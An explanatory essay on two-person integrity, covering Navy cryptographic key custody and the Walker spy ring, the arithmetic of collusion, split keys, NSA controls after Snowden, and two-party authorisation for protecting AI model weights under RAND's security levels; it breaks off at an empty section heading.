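The main burden of two-person integrity is staff time, which is why the retired Navy cryptologist Boyd complained about the scheduling. A post staffed around the clock needs 168 hours of work a week, or just over four people working 40 hours each. A second person on every watch doubles that, before allowing for leave and illness. Locks on the machines avoid much of this extra staffing, because the two people then have to meet only for tasks such as opening the safe, loading a key or destroying one. But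 a daily key must be changed even at weekends, and a station that changes it at midnight needs two qualified people awake then.

Dillon and colleagues gave TPI as the most obvious example of a Navy rule that suited ships better than Marines. Two people had to collect and destroy keys, and two had to watch any key not under double lock. A ship could easily provide the people, safes and locked spaces for this, but ground forces found it much harder. By the time the captains wrote, the Navy had granted waivers to tactical units, so the rule affected only units in garrison. The captains did not say when the Navy granted the waivers, so it is unclear whether Marines in the 1990–91 Gulf War had to follow TPI in the desert. They also gave no figures for the rule's cost.

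In their account of the war, most of the trouble had other causes. Marine custodians drove many miles across open desert to collect paper keys from a parent account, and could not keep up once the offensive began. The two large Marine forces in Saudi Arabia had brought different keys for similar circuits. They tried sharing a package of keys designed for operations involving several services, but units lost copies. Each loss forced everyone in the theatre using the package to change to a new edition, and after several losses the Marines went back to their own keys for internal circuits. TPI would have added to the burden of the journeys by requiring a second authorised person on each collection.

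The Army coped better, although many of its units also arrived without the right keys. It set up an office in the theatre that received keys from the NSA, distributed them and could recover from a compromise within 12 to 24 hours. It also sent some keys by radio, which reduced paper. Dillon and colleagues wanted the Marine Corps to adopt similar arrangements. Their comparison supports faster distribution, but it is weak evidence for or against TPI, since the national instruction on Top Secret keys presumably applied to the Army too.

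## Would two-person integrity have stopped the Walker ring?

If the Navy had enforced two-person integrity (TPI) from 1967, TPI would probably have prevented most of the ring's key thefts but almost none of its other thefts. This assumes the keys were Top Secret, the only keys TPI covers. Published accounts of the case seldom give the classification of a particular key list.

### The thefts one by one

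| Theft | What the thief took | Effect of TPI |
|---|---|---|
| Walker at the Norfolk photocopier, 1967 | Key list | Blocked |
| Walker, then Whitworth, in charge of keys on the *Niagara Falls* | Key lists, some for months ahead | Hindered |
| Whitworth's van at Alameda | Keys, messages and manuals | Blocked for keys only |
| Walker's courier papers at Norfolk | Messages and plans | Not touched |
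| Michael Walker on the *Nimitz* | Over 1,500 documents | Not touched |
| Arthur Walker at a defence contractor | Two reports | Not touched |

Walker copied his first list without anyone's help. Under TPI he could not have opened the safe without someone who knew the other combination, and that person would have had to keep the list in sight all the way to the photocopier. An honest partner would have asked why it was there. Walker could have tried to recruit the partner first, but that would have meant confiding in a colleague before he had a buyer. Without the list, he would also have found it harder to prove himself at the embassy. The KGB might still have taken him on. Naval History reports that Boris Solomatin, the station chief, also noticed papers about American submarines, which particularly troubled the Soviet fleet.

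The *Niagara Falls* is a harder case. A custodian has good reasons to open the safe and turn the pages of a list, and he needs only a few seconds unobserved to photograph it. Suppose he and a partner open the safe once a day, and the partner looks away for long enough on 1 percent of those days. The custodian then gets three or four chances a year, enough to fill Walker's two drops a year. He would, however, have had to carry a camera every day and wait for a chance, which is much riskier than working behind a locked door.

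At Alameda, Whitworth took material out of the communications centre and photographed it in a van. He could not have done this with a Top Secret key list if a partner had kept it in view. TPI would not have protected the decrypted messages he took. The Navy's early version of the rule may also have covered maintenance manuals. If so, it would have made it harder to steal the logic diagrams that his prosecutors emphasised.

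Michael Walker took documents that his ship was about to destroy, and Arthur took reports from his employer, so neither needed to open a safe that held cryptographic keys.

Two-person integrity would have kept the ring from selling cryptographic keys, its most valuable product, unless its members could find partners. They would still have had plenty of other classified material to sell, but only page by page.

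### The arithmetic of collusion

Suppose, for illustration, that 1 in 1,000 people with access to keys is disloyal. Nobody knows the true figure. If the Navy assigns partners at random, the chance that both members of a pair are disloyal is 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or 1 in 1,000,000.

A disloyal person can also recruit an honest partner. About 2 pairs in 1,000 contain exactly one disloyal member. If that member can recruit 5 percent of partners, about 1 pair in 10,000 will steal together. Recruitment accounts for 99 percent of the risk of joint theft.

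The table applies the same calculation to 10,000 accounts, each run by one pair.

| Chance of winning over a partner | Share of pairs that will steal | Expected number in 10,000 accounts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01 |
| 1% | 1 in 48,000 | 0.2 |
| 5% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 |
| 25% | 1 in 2,000 | 5 |
| 50% | 1 in 1,000 | 10 |
| *One custodian working alone* | *1 in 1,000* | *10* |

At 5 percent, the rule cuts the number of compromised accounts from ten to one, a large gain but far short of the thousandfold gain in the first calculation. At 50 percent, the gain disappears because either member of a pair might start a theft.

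Walker is known to have asked four people to spy, and three agreed, a much higher rate than 5 percent. His friend Jerry Whitworth, his brother Arthur and his son Michael said yes, and his daughter Laura refused. This rate is a poor estimate of how often a randomly assigned partner would agree, because Walker chose people he had known for years and whose weaknesses he understood. It may be too high even for the people he chose, since anyone else who refused and kept quiet would be missing from the record.

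Walker also made it easier for Whitworth to say yes by suggesting that the buyer was a friendly country. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Spy's Long Sentence Upheld*, the appeal judges found ample evidence that Whitworth knew the material was going to the Soviets. Some of that evidence came from Walker, who testified that Whitworth never pointed out anything about Israel or the Middle East but did highlight a message about American F-14 fighters entering Soviet airspace, according to the press report *Espionage Trial Focuses on Whitworth's Intent*. Even if Whitworth soon guessed the truth, the story may have helped persuade him to commit the first theft, and after that he had a crime of his own to hide.

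Thefts by insiders working together are common enough elsewhere to take seriously. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan, 2014), which draws lessons for nuclear facilities from spying, bank robbery and other insider crimes, cites a database in which conspiracies among insiders made up about 10 percent of the crimes. That share would be far smaller if disloyal people only met by chance. However, it covers only crimes that happened, many of them presumably at places without a two-person rule, so it does not show how often two insiders will conspire. The guide also reports a survey in which most nuclear security experts thought a single insider was a highly credible threat, and none thought a group of insiders was.

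Criminals can also force two honest people to cooperate. In December 2004, robbers held the families of two Northern Bank officials in Belfast who could together open the vault, and forced the officials to hand over £26.5 million. *Two-Person Control* (Pedersen, 2017), a history written for Sandia National Laboratories, discusses this robbery alongside the 1983 robbery of the Brink's-Mat warehouse near Heathrow. In the Brink's-Mat case, an insider told the gang which two guards held the keys and combinations to the vault, and the robbers poured a flammable liquid over both men.

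Coercion is less useful for stealing keys than for stealing gold. The victims report the crime as soon as they are safe, and the NSA can then replace the stolen keys, so the robber gets no continuing supply. A spy who wants to copy keys for years needs a partner who will stay silent that whole time.

### Choosing and changing partners

The calculation depends on random assignment, so the people who share a safe should not choose each other. If Walker had been allowed to choose his partner, he could have picked Whitworth, who had worked under him in San Diego. Walker was the officer in charge of the keys on the *Niagara Falls*, and an officer in that job may well draw up the duty roster too. Someone outside the account should make the assignments and keep close friends and relatives apart.

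Rotating partners gives a disloyal custodian less time to recruit any one of them. Walker knew Whitworth for years before making his offer in 1974, and a custodian whose partner changed every month or two could not prepare a recruit so carefully. A new partner may also notice a bad habit that the old one had stopped seeing.

But rotation pairs the disloyal person with more people. If he works with twelve partners in a year, and each has a 5 percent chance of agreeing, the chance that at least one would agree is 46 percent. One session with a willing partner might be enough to photograph every list in the safe, including those for later months.

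Rotation therefore works only if the people who refuse also report him. If half of them do, each approach has a 5 percent chance of success and a 47.5 percent chance of exposure, so he is more than nine times as likely to be exposed as to succeed. If only one in ten reports him, he is less than twice as likely to be exposed as to succeed.

Walker's family was slow to report him. Laura refused to join the ring in 1979 but did not report her father at the time. His wife, Barbara, had known since the 1960s. According to Naval History, Laura eventually persuaded her mother to speak to the authorities in November 1984. A radioman with no family tie to Walker might have reported him sooner, but he might also have hesitated to ruin a shipmate over one conversation. Bunn and Sagan cite a study of insiders who sabotaged computer systems. In 97 percent of the cases, supervisors or colleagues had already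 noticed worrying behaviour, and their organisations had ignored it.

### An honest partner who does not watch

Custodians can stop following a two-person rule even when no spy is involved. In 1904 a committee of the American Bankers' Association complained that attendants at safe-deposit vaults were often "handling both keys", sometimes while the customer was out of sight. The committee, quoted by Pedersen, blamed excessive courtesy by the attendants or laziness by the customers.

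The same shortcut is tempting with keys. Boyd, the retired Navy cryptologist who commented on Schneier's blog, recalled that after Walker's arrest most safes for cryptographic material were "a safe within a safe", and nobody was meant to know both combinations. When a key change is due at midnight and the second person is asleep or ashore, the easiest solution is to give the man on watch the missing combination by telephone. He can then open the safe alone until someone changes the combination, which may be two years later under the Navy's 2017 rules. He would have to fill in both opening logs himself, but a friend who had shared the combination might sign for him too.

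Norman (2004) argues in *With safety and security, more can be less* that the most dedicated workers will defeat a security measure that stops them from doing their jobs. They prop open locked doors and write down long passwords, because the work is certain while the threat is only possible. Bunn and Sagan add that friendship, family ties and union solidarity make people less likely to follow strict rules.

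Rank causes a different difficulty, because spotting an incorrect procedure is easier than challenging a superior about it. A junior clerk who sees the account manager turn away with a key list has to question someone who may assess his performance. Nobody seems to have measured how often clerks in that position stay silent. Bunn and Sagan give an example of rank defeating a safeguard. In 1984, after Indian prime minister Indira Gandhi ordered an attack on Sikh separatists, officials suggested keeping Sikh bodyguards to the outer perimeter of her compound. She refused for political reasons, and two of the guards killed her that October.

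TPI also sometimes relies on packaging. The Air Force, for example, let one person carry a wrapped Top Secret key across a base. Bunn and Sagan describe a study of 120 types of seal in common commercial and government use. Testers defeated all of them with materials from a hardware shop, in about five minutes on average, and the usual inspections would have missed the tampering. The NSA's packaging may be better than these ordinary seals, but the result is a reason to prefer having two people carry the key.

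### Does a second person make others careless?

In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, Sagan (2004) warned that adding guards to nuclear sites after the September 11 attacks could make the sites less secure. He gave three reasons. More guards mean a greater chance that one is an enemy. People do less when they expect others to do the job, which Sagan called social shirking. And an organisation that feels safer may take more risks.

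His argument about infiltration applies only partly to keys. One disloyal guard can open a gate or shoot his colleagues, but a custodian who knows only one of the two combinations cannot open the safe. TPI does need more custodians, though. An account with two people for each combination has four possible pairs, and on the earlier assumptions (1 in 1,000 disloyal, 5 percent recruitable) about 4 such accounts in 10,000 would contain a pair willing to steal. That is four times the figure for a single fixed pair, but a tenth of the roughly 40 in 10,000 that would be at risk if any of the four could open the safe alone.

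Shirking matters more. *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn 2004) gives an example from Sagan in which one guard is 75 percent effective and each extra guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Two guards are then 60 percent effective each and 84 percent effective together, if either can stop an attack. With six guards, the total falls to zero. The combined figure is misleading for keys because one of the two people may be the thief, and then only the other's 60 percent counts.

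Bunn objected that nobody had public data on how strong shirking was. If each extra guard reduced the others' effectiveness by 15 percent of its current level, instead of 15 points, total effectiveness would rise far higher and never collapse. He also noted that a larger force makes a two-man rule possible, and that Russia's nuclear weapons guards use a three-man rule. *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) simulated Sagan's ideas and found that infiltration could make extra guards counterproductive, while shirking wasted effort and made infiltration worse. The simulation started from Sagan's hypotheses and used no real security records, so it shows that his argument is consistent but not how large the effects are.

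Norman cites NASA's Genesis spacecraft as a case of many checkers missing an error. More than 100 people reviewed it, but it crashed in 2004, apparently because someone had installed its switches upside down. Likewise, the witness to a key list's destruction may sign more readily if he thinks the central office or the auditor would catch a mistake.

### What inspectors found at the NSA

The best public inspection results are for the NSA, which writes the rules for keys. After Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, leaked many of its documents in 2013, the agency planned 40 measures against insiders. One required two people for entry to data centres and machine rooms. The DOD Office of Inspector General (2016) audited whether the NSA had implemented some of these measures effectively. According to FCW's *Watchdog* (2017), the auditors examined seven and found that the NSA had fully or partly implemented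 four, including two-person access.

The auditors still concluded that the NSA's actions "did not fully meet the intent" of reducing the risk from insiders (Government Executive, 2017). The agency had not effectively cut the number of people with special privileges, or fully introduced technology to oversee what they did. The technology site Motherboard reported that the auditors also found the NSA had not consistently secured server racks at its new data centre in Utah and two other sites. Requiring two people at the door gives less protection if the racks are unsecured, because someone already inside may be able to reach the machines alone.

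According to Defense One (2019), a 2019 report by the NSA's inspector general criticised data centres and equipment rooms that lacked proper two-person access controls. This was six years after the Snowden leaks and three years after Pentagon auditors had listed those controls among the measures the NSA had put in place.

These findings concern doors and computers, not safes that hold keys, and the published accounts omit how many rooms failed and for how long. A safe with two combinations is also easier to check than a large data centre with many staff. There seem to be no public figures for how often Navy inspectors find a shared combination or a custodian alone with a Top Secret key. Such figures would be incomplete anyway, because an inspector can test the locks and compare the two opening logs but cannot tell whether the second person was watching on a night six months earlier.

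## How can a secret be used without anyone being able to copy it?

Two-person integrity (TPI) protects a key only while the second person is paying attention. But a cipher machine needs the key and its operators do not, so another way to prevent copying is to keep the key away from people. Since the 1980s, the American military has been moving toward this by hiding keys in packaging, sending them electronically, and encrypting them until they reach the machine that uses them. All of these methods still leave something for a lone insider to take.

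### Tape in a canister

The tape in a key canister is divided into segments, usually one for each cryptoperiod, and the operator pulls out only the one he needs. Under the U.S. Navy's 2017 manual, a canister still counts as sealed after someone has started using it, and the segments come out only in order. If the authorities cancel a future key early, staff may not remove and destroy it until they have used or destroyed all the segments before it. They put the canister in a plastic bag with a copy of the cancellation message so nobody loads the cancelled key by mistake.

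To copy a month of keys from a canister, Walker would have had to either pull out all the tape at once and explain the loose strip, or copy one segment a day. A radioman who changes the key one day in three could still copy about ten days' keys a month without disturbing anything. A foreign intelligence service that had recorded the encrypted traffic would pay for those keys.

Some canisters hold several copies of each segment. Users must destroy the spare copies immediately after use, but they keep the last one until after the cryptoperiod ends, which gives them time to copy it. An unissued canister can stay in the custodian's safe for up to five days after the month in which it expires. If the keys are classified below Top Secret, he can be alone with it. He could pull out the whole tape and photograph it, but he would then have to show an emptied canister to the person witnessing its destruction.

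### Keys in a fill device

An electronic key is a string of binary digits. The operator transfers it by cable from a fill device to the cipher machine and never needs to see it. A camera can't copy a key transferred this way, but a second fill device can receive a perfect copy in seconds.

According to the U.S. Army's *Techniques for Communications Security* (2020), the newer fill devices then in service logged every action involving a key, and the account's computer could collect the logs. Custody accounting had no such record of copying. If a sailor loads a key into two devices when only one machine needs it, the log should show both transfers. However, someone has to read the log and ask about the second transfer, and the log covers only what passes through that fill device. The KGB gave Walker a device for reading rotor wiring, and an intelligence service could presumably build one that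 extracts a key directly from a machine with an open port.

The U.S. Navy accepts these records in place of a witness. A manager working alone may destroy an electronic key on the account's computer, because the computer records his name and what he did. Two people must still watch when someone erases a key from an older device that keeps no log.

Electronic destruction also has a weakness that burning paper does not. If staff restore the account's computer from a backup tape after a failure, every key they have destroyed since the backup reappears, and they must destroy it again. The keys on the tape are presumably encrypted, as they are on the computer, so a thief would need more than the tape.

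### Changing keys by radio

Over-the-air rekeying sends a new key through the communications link that it will protect. It uses two kinds of key. A traffic key encrypts messages, and a key-encryption key encrypts only other keys. The procedure has three steps:

1. Every station on the network loads the same key-encryption key, usually from a fill device.
2. When the traffic key is due to change, a control station encrypts the new one under the key-encryption key and transmits it.
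3. Each receiving machine decrypts the new traffic key internally and starts using it.

Nobody at the receiving stations handles the traffic key or has a chance to extract it from the machine, so the U.S. Navy does not require two people there for a Top Secret rekeying. It does require two people when a station loads the key-encryption key.

The military began using the method in 1988, three years after Walker's arrest. David Winters, a naval officer who promoted it, later presented it as the answer to "Walker" style threats. In a 2018 comment on Schneier's blog, he said he and his colleagues succeeded by "throwing out the old crypto key production, distribution, and handling paradigm". He was describing his own work, and the method had other advantages, such as reducing the paper that couriers had to carry.

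The security gain depends on how people handle the key-encryption key. Suppose a network changes its traffic key every day and its key-encryption key once a month. A radioman who loads both alone on the first of the month could copy them. A foreign service that understood the equipment and recorded the radio signals could then recover each day's new traffic key for the rest of the month, just as if it had a photographed key list. But a ship now needs two people for the sensitive step only once a month, instead of every day.

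The method also makes the control station the best place to steal keys. A thief could copy a printed key list from any of its holders. With over-the-air rekeying, only the control station needs to handle the traffic keys, but an insider there could take all of them.

A related method, over-the-air transfer, sends a key through a secure link into a fill device at the other end, for use on another circuit. This avoids the need for a courier but gives the recipient a key he can copy, so the Navy requires two people at each end if the key is Top Secret and unencrypted.

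### Decrypting the key inside the machine

The U.S. Army aims to keep keys encrypted until someone loads them into the equipment that will use them. An account encrypts a set of keys under a transfer key that no other account uses. It can then email the encrypted set over the military's secret-level network. The recipient puts the transfer key into a fill device, adds the encrypted set and loads the keys into the equipment.

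A thief who copies the package learns nothing without the transfer key. Copies of the package stay in the recipient's mailbox and on his computer, and the Army tells units to have procedures for deleting them. Erasing every copy of the transfer key makes any missed copy of the package useless. Paper keys were harder to protect because the material that traveled and got left lying around was itself the secret. With this method, the bulky package is harmless on its own, and the transfer key is small enough to guard closely.

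But somebody must still carry the transfer key unencrypted. For one system, which lets aircraft identify each other as friendly, the Army allows the same fill device to carry both the transfer key and the encrypted keys. Anyone who can extract the contents of that device can decrypt the keys.

Public-key encryption reduces the need to carry keys. Each account has a public key that anyone may know and a private key that is kept secret. The sender looks up the recipient's public key in a directory and uses it to encrypt the package, which only the recipient's private key can decrypt. The two accounts never have to share a secret beforehand. The Army also uses seed keys, which let a machine obtain its working key electronically from a central facility, and considers this the most secure way to deliver a key.

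The strongest arrangement is equipment that accepts an encrypted key, decrypts it internally and cannot output it. The Army does not require units to account for a key once it is inside such equipment, because no one can copy it there. The processor that handles an account's keys also erases itself if someone removes its cover.

An insider who is alone with the machine can still read and copy any message it decrypts, and he might feed it recorded messages while it still holds the right key. But he cannot give a foreign service the ability to decrypt messages itself. He would be back to photographing messages one at a time, which takes far more film than copying keys. Designers of hardware for AI models want a similar limit, so that people can use a model without being able to extract its weights.

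### Splitting a key in two

The transfer key and the cipher machine's first key still have to reach the machine somehow. Split knowledge makes this safer by dividing a secret so that no single holder has any usable part of it. The usual formula is

**K = A XOR B**

where K is the key, A is a random string of the same length, and B is whatever makes the equation true. XOR compares two binary digits and gives 0 if they are the same and 1 if they differ. To split a key, a machine generates A at random and calculates B = K XOR A. One person gets A and another gets B.

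For a four-digit key of 1011, suppose the random string is 0110:

| | Digit 1 | Digit 2 | Digit 3 | Digit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K (the key) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A (random) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B = K XOR A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Combining A and B in the same way gives 1011 again.

The person with A knows nothing about K, because the machine chose A without reference to it. B does depend on the key, so it might seem to give something away. But the holder of B = 1101 can try every possible key and find that each one fits:

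| If the key were | A would have to be |
|---|---|
| 0000 | 1101 |
| 0001 | 1100 |
| 0010 | 1111 |
| 1011 (the real key) | 0110 |
| 1111 | 0010 |

The full table has sixteen rows, one for each possible key, and each row needs a different A. The machine was equally likely to pick any of the sixteen, so B is no more likely under one key than under another. Someone who holds B has a 1 in 16 chance of guessing the key, the same as a stranger. With a real key of 128 binary digits, the chance is about 1 in 3.4 × 10³⁸.

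Cutting the key in half would be much worse. If one person held 10 and the other 11, each would know two of the four digits and have only four keys to try instead of sixteen. Someone with half of a 128-digit key would have 2⁶⁴ possibilities left, which a government with enough computers could search.

The machine must use each random string only once, because B is the key encrypted with A, just as one-time tape encrypts a message. Boak told his NSA students that such a system seems absolutely secure, but that its security drops to roughly zero if anyone uses the same tape twice. If the machine uses 0110 again to split a second key, 0010, the second B is 0100. Someone holding both B strings can combine them to get 1001, which is also the two real keys combined. If he later learns the old key, he can calculate the new one.

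### What a split key adds to two locks

Once a safe with two combinations is open, either person can photograph the whole paper key inside if the other looks away. With a split key, each person has only one half, and a photograph of that half is useless by itself. Neither person needs to watch the other as long as the halves stay apart.

The rule also protects the key against some ordinary lapses. If one person leaves his half on a desk overnight, a thief who finds it still does not have the whole key. An account can give copies of A to two people and copies of B to two others so that work continues when someone is ill, just as it divides a safe's combinations between two groups.

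Split knowledge doesn't prevent collusion, and in one respect it makes collusion easier. Two people have to be at a safe together to open it without forcing it or sharing a combination. But they can steal the halves of a key months apart, in different cities, and a foreign service can put the halves together. A spy who recruits the holder of one half this year and the holder of the other next year gets the whole key, which is useful if it is still in use or still protects recorded messages.

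Changing the halves regularly limits this. A machine can generate a new random string, such as 0101, and combine it with each half. A changes from 0110 to 0011 and B from 1101 to 1000, but together they still give 1011. Someone who stole the old A and the new B would get 1110, the wrong key. Changing the halves does not protect an expired key if a thief copied both halves while they matched.

In the machines described here, the key must also be whole at some point. A machine that splits an existing key has the whole key first. Two people can avoid this by each generating a random share and defining the key as the combination, so that nobody holds the whole key before its first use. But an ordinary cipher machine still needs the whole key to encrypt or decrypt anything. Cryptographers have designed other systems in which several computers each calculate with their own share and never assemble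 the key.

The whole key ends up inside a machine, so its security again depends on the people with access to that machine. If the machine has a port through which someone can extract the key, having two people each load half protects the key only until it is loaded. The Navy therefore puts two locks on such equipment or requires two people to keep it in view.

### The NSA's rule for system administrators

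Computers that hold secrets also need people to run them. A system administrator sets up accounts, fixes faults and manages the logs, and can often read far more than the job requires. Edward Snowden was an administrator in Hawaii, employed by a company that worked for the NSA. The DOD Office of Inspector General found that an NSA contractor there had taken about 1.5 million classified and sensitive documents between August 2012 and May 2013.

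On 18 June 2013, less than two weeks after the first press reports, the NSA's director, Keith Alexander, told Congress that the agency was working on a two-person rule for administrators and on ways to block people from taking information out. He called it "work in progress" (House Intelligence Committee, *Disclosure of National Security Agency Surveillance Programs*, 2013). According to The Washington Times (2013), he said that about 1,000 administrators had this kind of access, most of them contractors.

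Dark Reading's *NSA Tests IT Access Control Restrictions* describes a strict version of the rule, in which two people with similar authority and experience would have to be present before anyone could access highly sensitive data, even for maintenance. Their similar standing would make it easier for one to challenge the other. Alexander later said the rule was in force and an administrator could access or move important information only with another administrator present. But the agency still had some 15,000 sites to fix, according to LinuxSecurity.

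The NSA's director wanted all 40 of its new security measures finished by June 2015. That month the agency told Congress it had completed 34. In 2016 Pentagon auditors visited the NSA's headquarters, its Texas and Utah centres and a research laboratory at North Carolina State University, and examined seven measures.

| Measure | What the auditors found |
|---|---|
| New system for managing administrators | Implemented |
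| Count of administrators across the agency | Implemented |
| Two-person access to data centres and machine rooms | Partly implemented |
| Two-stage authentication for administrators | Partly implemented |
| Technology to monitor people with special access | Not effectively implemented |
| Fewer people with special access | No reduction |
| Fewer people allowed to move data on removable media | No reduction |

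For two-person access, the auditors found that the sites consistently followed the process for authorising people to enter. However, the NSA left some server racks unlocked and had no guidance on managing keys, presumably the physical keys to the racks.

The NSA had trouble counting the people whose access it wanted to control. Before Snowden's leaks, it did not know how many people had special access, and officials no longer had the spreadsheet they had used to keep track. The list of people allowed to move data on removable media had become corrupted in the months before the breach. The NSA asked everyone who needed that permission to reapply, then treated the number of applications as a reduction from an earlier estimate that it could not support. The number of approved people rose over the next year.

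NSA officials said they had acted quickly because the danger was urgent, and that no single measure could eliminate the threat from insiders. The auditors accepted that the agency had reduced some risks, but criticized it mainly for having no overall strategy and for reporting measures as complete when they were only partly done. Much of the published report is blacked out, so outsiders cannot tell how serious the remaining gaps were.

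The measure the auditors checked was also narrower than the rule Alexander had described. It controlled who could enter a room, but an administrator can copy files over a network without going near the server. Two-stage authentication normally makes one person prove his identity twice, so it would not stop an authorised administrator from stealing. Monitoring might catch him, but the NSA had not fully introduced it. The NSA's own inspector general had found gaps in two-person access as of March 2018, according to the security company Sophos, and criticised them in 2019.

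## How is two-person control applied to model weights today?

AI developers have much the same problem that the NSA had with its system administrators. Some employees need so much access to the computers holding a model's weights that they could copy the weights. One remedy is two-party authorisation, a computer control that blocks an action until a second authorised person approves it. The second person does not normally stay to watch the work, so the control is weaker than the two-person integrity (TPI) that the Navy requires for a Top Secret key.

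### The path of the weights

A developer trains a model on a cluster of thousands of specialised processors called accelerators, which adjust the weights over weeks or months. The training program regularly saves a copy of the weights to storage so that a fault does not destroy the work. After training, the developer copies the weights to the machines that answer users' questions and gives some researchers access to adjust the model or study how it works. Some developers also let a partner run the model at its own site.

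*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND, lists the environments that need protection: training, research, the company's own use of the model, public use over the internet, and use at another organisation's site. The table shows where a developer could require a second person in these environments.

| Place | Who or what reads the weights | What a second person could approve |
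|---|---|---|
| Training cluster | The training program; engineers fixing faults | Changes to the program; logging in to the cluster |
| Storage | Copying and backup tools; administrators | Each new copy; release of the decryption key |
| Research machines | Researchers and their tools | Each session; each new tool |
| Serving machines | The program that answers users | New versions of that program; new sites |
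| A partner's site | The partner's machines and staff | Sending the copy; changes to the partner's software |

People cannot approve every use of the weights, because a serving machine reads them for each word it produces. A developer can require approval only for less frequent steps, such as copying the weights, logging in to a machine or changing a program. Program changes matter as much as copies because an engineer who can alter the program that reads the weights can make it send them elsewhere. RAND therefore treats any code that can access the weights as sensitive, along with configuration files that affect security.

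### A request for access

In May 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards against misuse and theft, which it calls AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). In its announcement Anthropic described two-party authorisation as a practice it had taken from other security-conscious organisations. The fullest description of the control is in Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). Suppose an engineer needs a model's weights on a test machine to find a fault:

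1. She proves her identity with a physical security key, a small device that she carries, and writes down why she needs the weights.
2. A second person considers the request at the time she makes it, and approves or refuses it.
3. If he approves, she gets access for a limited period, after which the system withdraws it automatically.
4. The system logs her access.

RAND also asks that staff be able to add to the log but not edit it. Against stronger attackers, it calls for hardware that prevents editing, such as a one-way data link to a separate network.

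Anthropic expects this control to make the theft of any one employee's account less likely to expose the weights. It can also greatly reduce the hours of access that the security team has to monitor. If 100 engineers had permanent access, a thief could try to use their accounts during 100 × 8,760 = 876,000 account-hours a year. If each engineer instead made 50 two-hour requests a year, the total would be 10,000 hours, or about 1 percent as much. These figures are invented, but the reduction would be similar in any company where people need the weights only occasionally.

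The engineer may be alone with the weights for those two hours, though, so another control has to stop her from copying them. Under RAND's third security level, even authorised users may not read the weights directly. They must use an approved tool that is hard to abuse, a machine that limits how much data can leave it, or a computer cut off from all networks in a room where nobody may bring in or take out a storage device.

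The approver must also understand what he is approving. The Navy wants a second person who can recognise an incorrect procedure, but an approver who knows little about the engineer's work can judge only whether her reason sounds plausible. This is harder when there are many requests. In the invented example, 100 engineers making 50 requests each would produce about 20 requests per working day. Anthropic's report does not give the number of requests, how often approvers refuse them, or who chooses the approver, which matters as much here as it does for a two-person safe.

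Emergencies are the other difficulty. If a service fails at night and no approver answers, someone will want to get in alone. Many computer systems have an emergency account that gives immediate access and alerts the security team, which reviews the case afterwards. The sealed envelopes in which Navy staff keep the combinations of a two-person safe serve the same purpose and have the same weakness, because the check comes after the access.

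RAND called it critical that nobody be able to bypass the approvals for security-related code, whether through a "force submit" button or by reaching the files another way. At its highest security level, RAND recommended that a company leave a service down rather than break a security rule, and accept losing data forever if staff lose the key. Anthropic's report does not describe an emergency override for two-party control. However, its list of remaining work includes "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls", so some of Anthropic's controls had exceptions in May 2025.

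### RAND's five levels

RAND's 2024 report introduced the five security levels now used in much of the debate about weights. Its researchers interviewed about thirty experts, including security staff at leading AI companies, and defined each level by the attackers it should stop. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | What RAND asks about insiders | What RAND asks about approvals |
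|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Access only for relevant groups of employees | No second approver |
| 2 | Professional opportunists | The threat model "does not include insider threats" | No second approver |
| 3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Background checks for all staff, and screening every six months for people with access to weights | Copying all the weights needs "per-instance approval by multiple people, including a key executive stakeholder"; at least two people approve changes to sensitive code |
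| 4 | Most standard operations by leading state agencies | A reliability programme like the one for US nuclear weapons staff; occasional integrity tests | "No single individual or pair of individuals" can reach the machines without further approval or validation |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the strongest states | Protection equal to that for Top Secret compartmented information | Nobody "can interact with the system alone without other trusted authorized personnel" |

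A company at level 2 could have good passwords, encryption and guards but no defence designed for a dishonest employee. RAND acknowledged this and called insiders "one of the biggest risks" for a system at that level. A second approver first appears at level 3, and a rule like the Navy's, under which nobody may work alone, appears only at level 5.

The level 4 rule is stricter than TPI in that two conspirators would still need approval or validation from someone or something else, whereas two Navy custodians who conspire can open a safe. Level 4 also requires at least 24 hours between proposing a change to the code that handles the weights and adopting it. This gives other engineers time to notice a malicious change, even if a thief has taken over two accounts overnight and used one to approve a change made from the other.

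RAND's experts estimated that a crime syndicate would have a 60 to 80 percent chance of bribing or otherwise winning over an employee at a given target, and that the strongest states would have more than an 80 percent chance. They gave a crime syndicate at most a 20 percent chance of getting an agent hired, but again gave the strongest states more than 80 percent. These figures are rough averages of opinion, and winning over an employee does not guarantee getting the weights. The odds are probably much lower for a disloyal custodian, who has to win over one particular partner, while an outsider can approach any of hundreds of employees.

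This is one reason the number of people with access matters. RAND's third level allows up to 20 people to copy the weights, 50 to work with them directly on an isolated network, and 100 to use tools with limited output. If 1 in 1,000 employees is disloyal, as in the earlier illustration, a group of 20 has a 2 percent chance of including at least one disloyal person. The chance is 10 percent for 100 people and 63 percent for 1,000. Some of the experts insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens. Others thought such a cut was unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified.

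RAND presented the levels as a rough guide, not a standard that a company could certify itself against. The experts largely agreed about levels 1 and 2 and disagreed most about levels 4 and 5. Some thought level 3 would stop every attacker, while others thought nothing would much hinder the strongest states. RAND judged in 2024 that no company could yet reach level 5.

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's scheme to the techniques and know-how that make models better or cheaper to train. It adds a second set of five levels for companies to use alongside their protection of weights. A company might choose level 4 for its weights and only level 2 for its techniques.

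Two-person control works poorly for this second kind of secret. Weights are large files that a company can keep in a few places, but a technique may be a single idea that dozens of researchers know, and any of them can reveal it in a private conversation, where a company can't require a second person. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues instead rely mainly on compartments, so that fewer people know the whole of anything, much as the NSA limited how many units shared a cryptographic key.

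### The Security Level 5 Task Force

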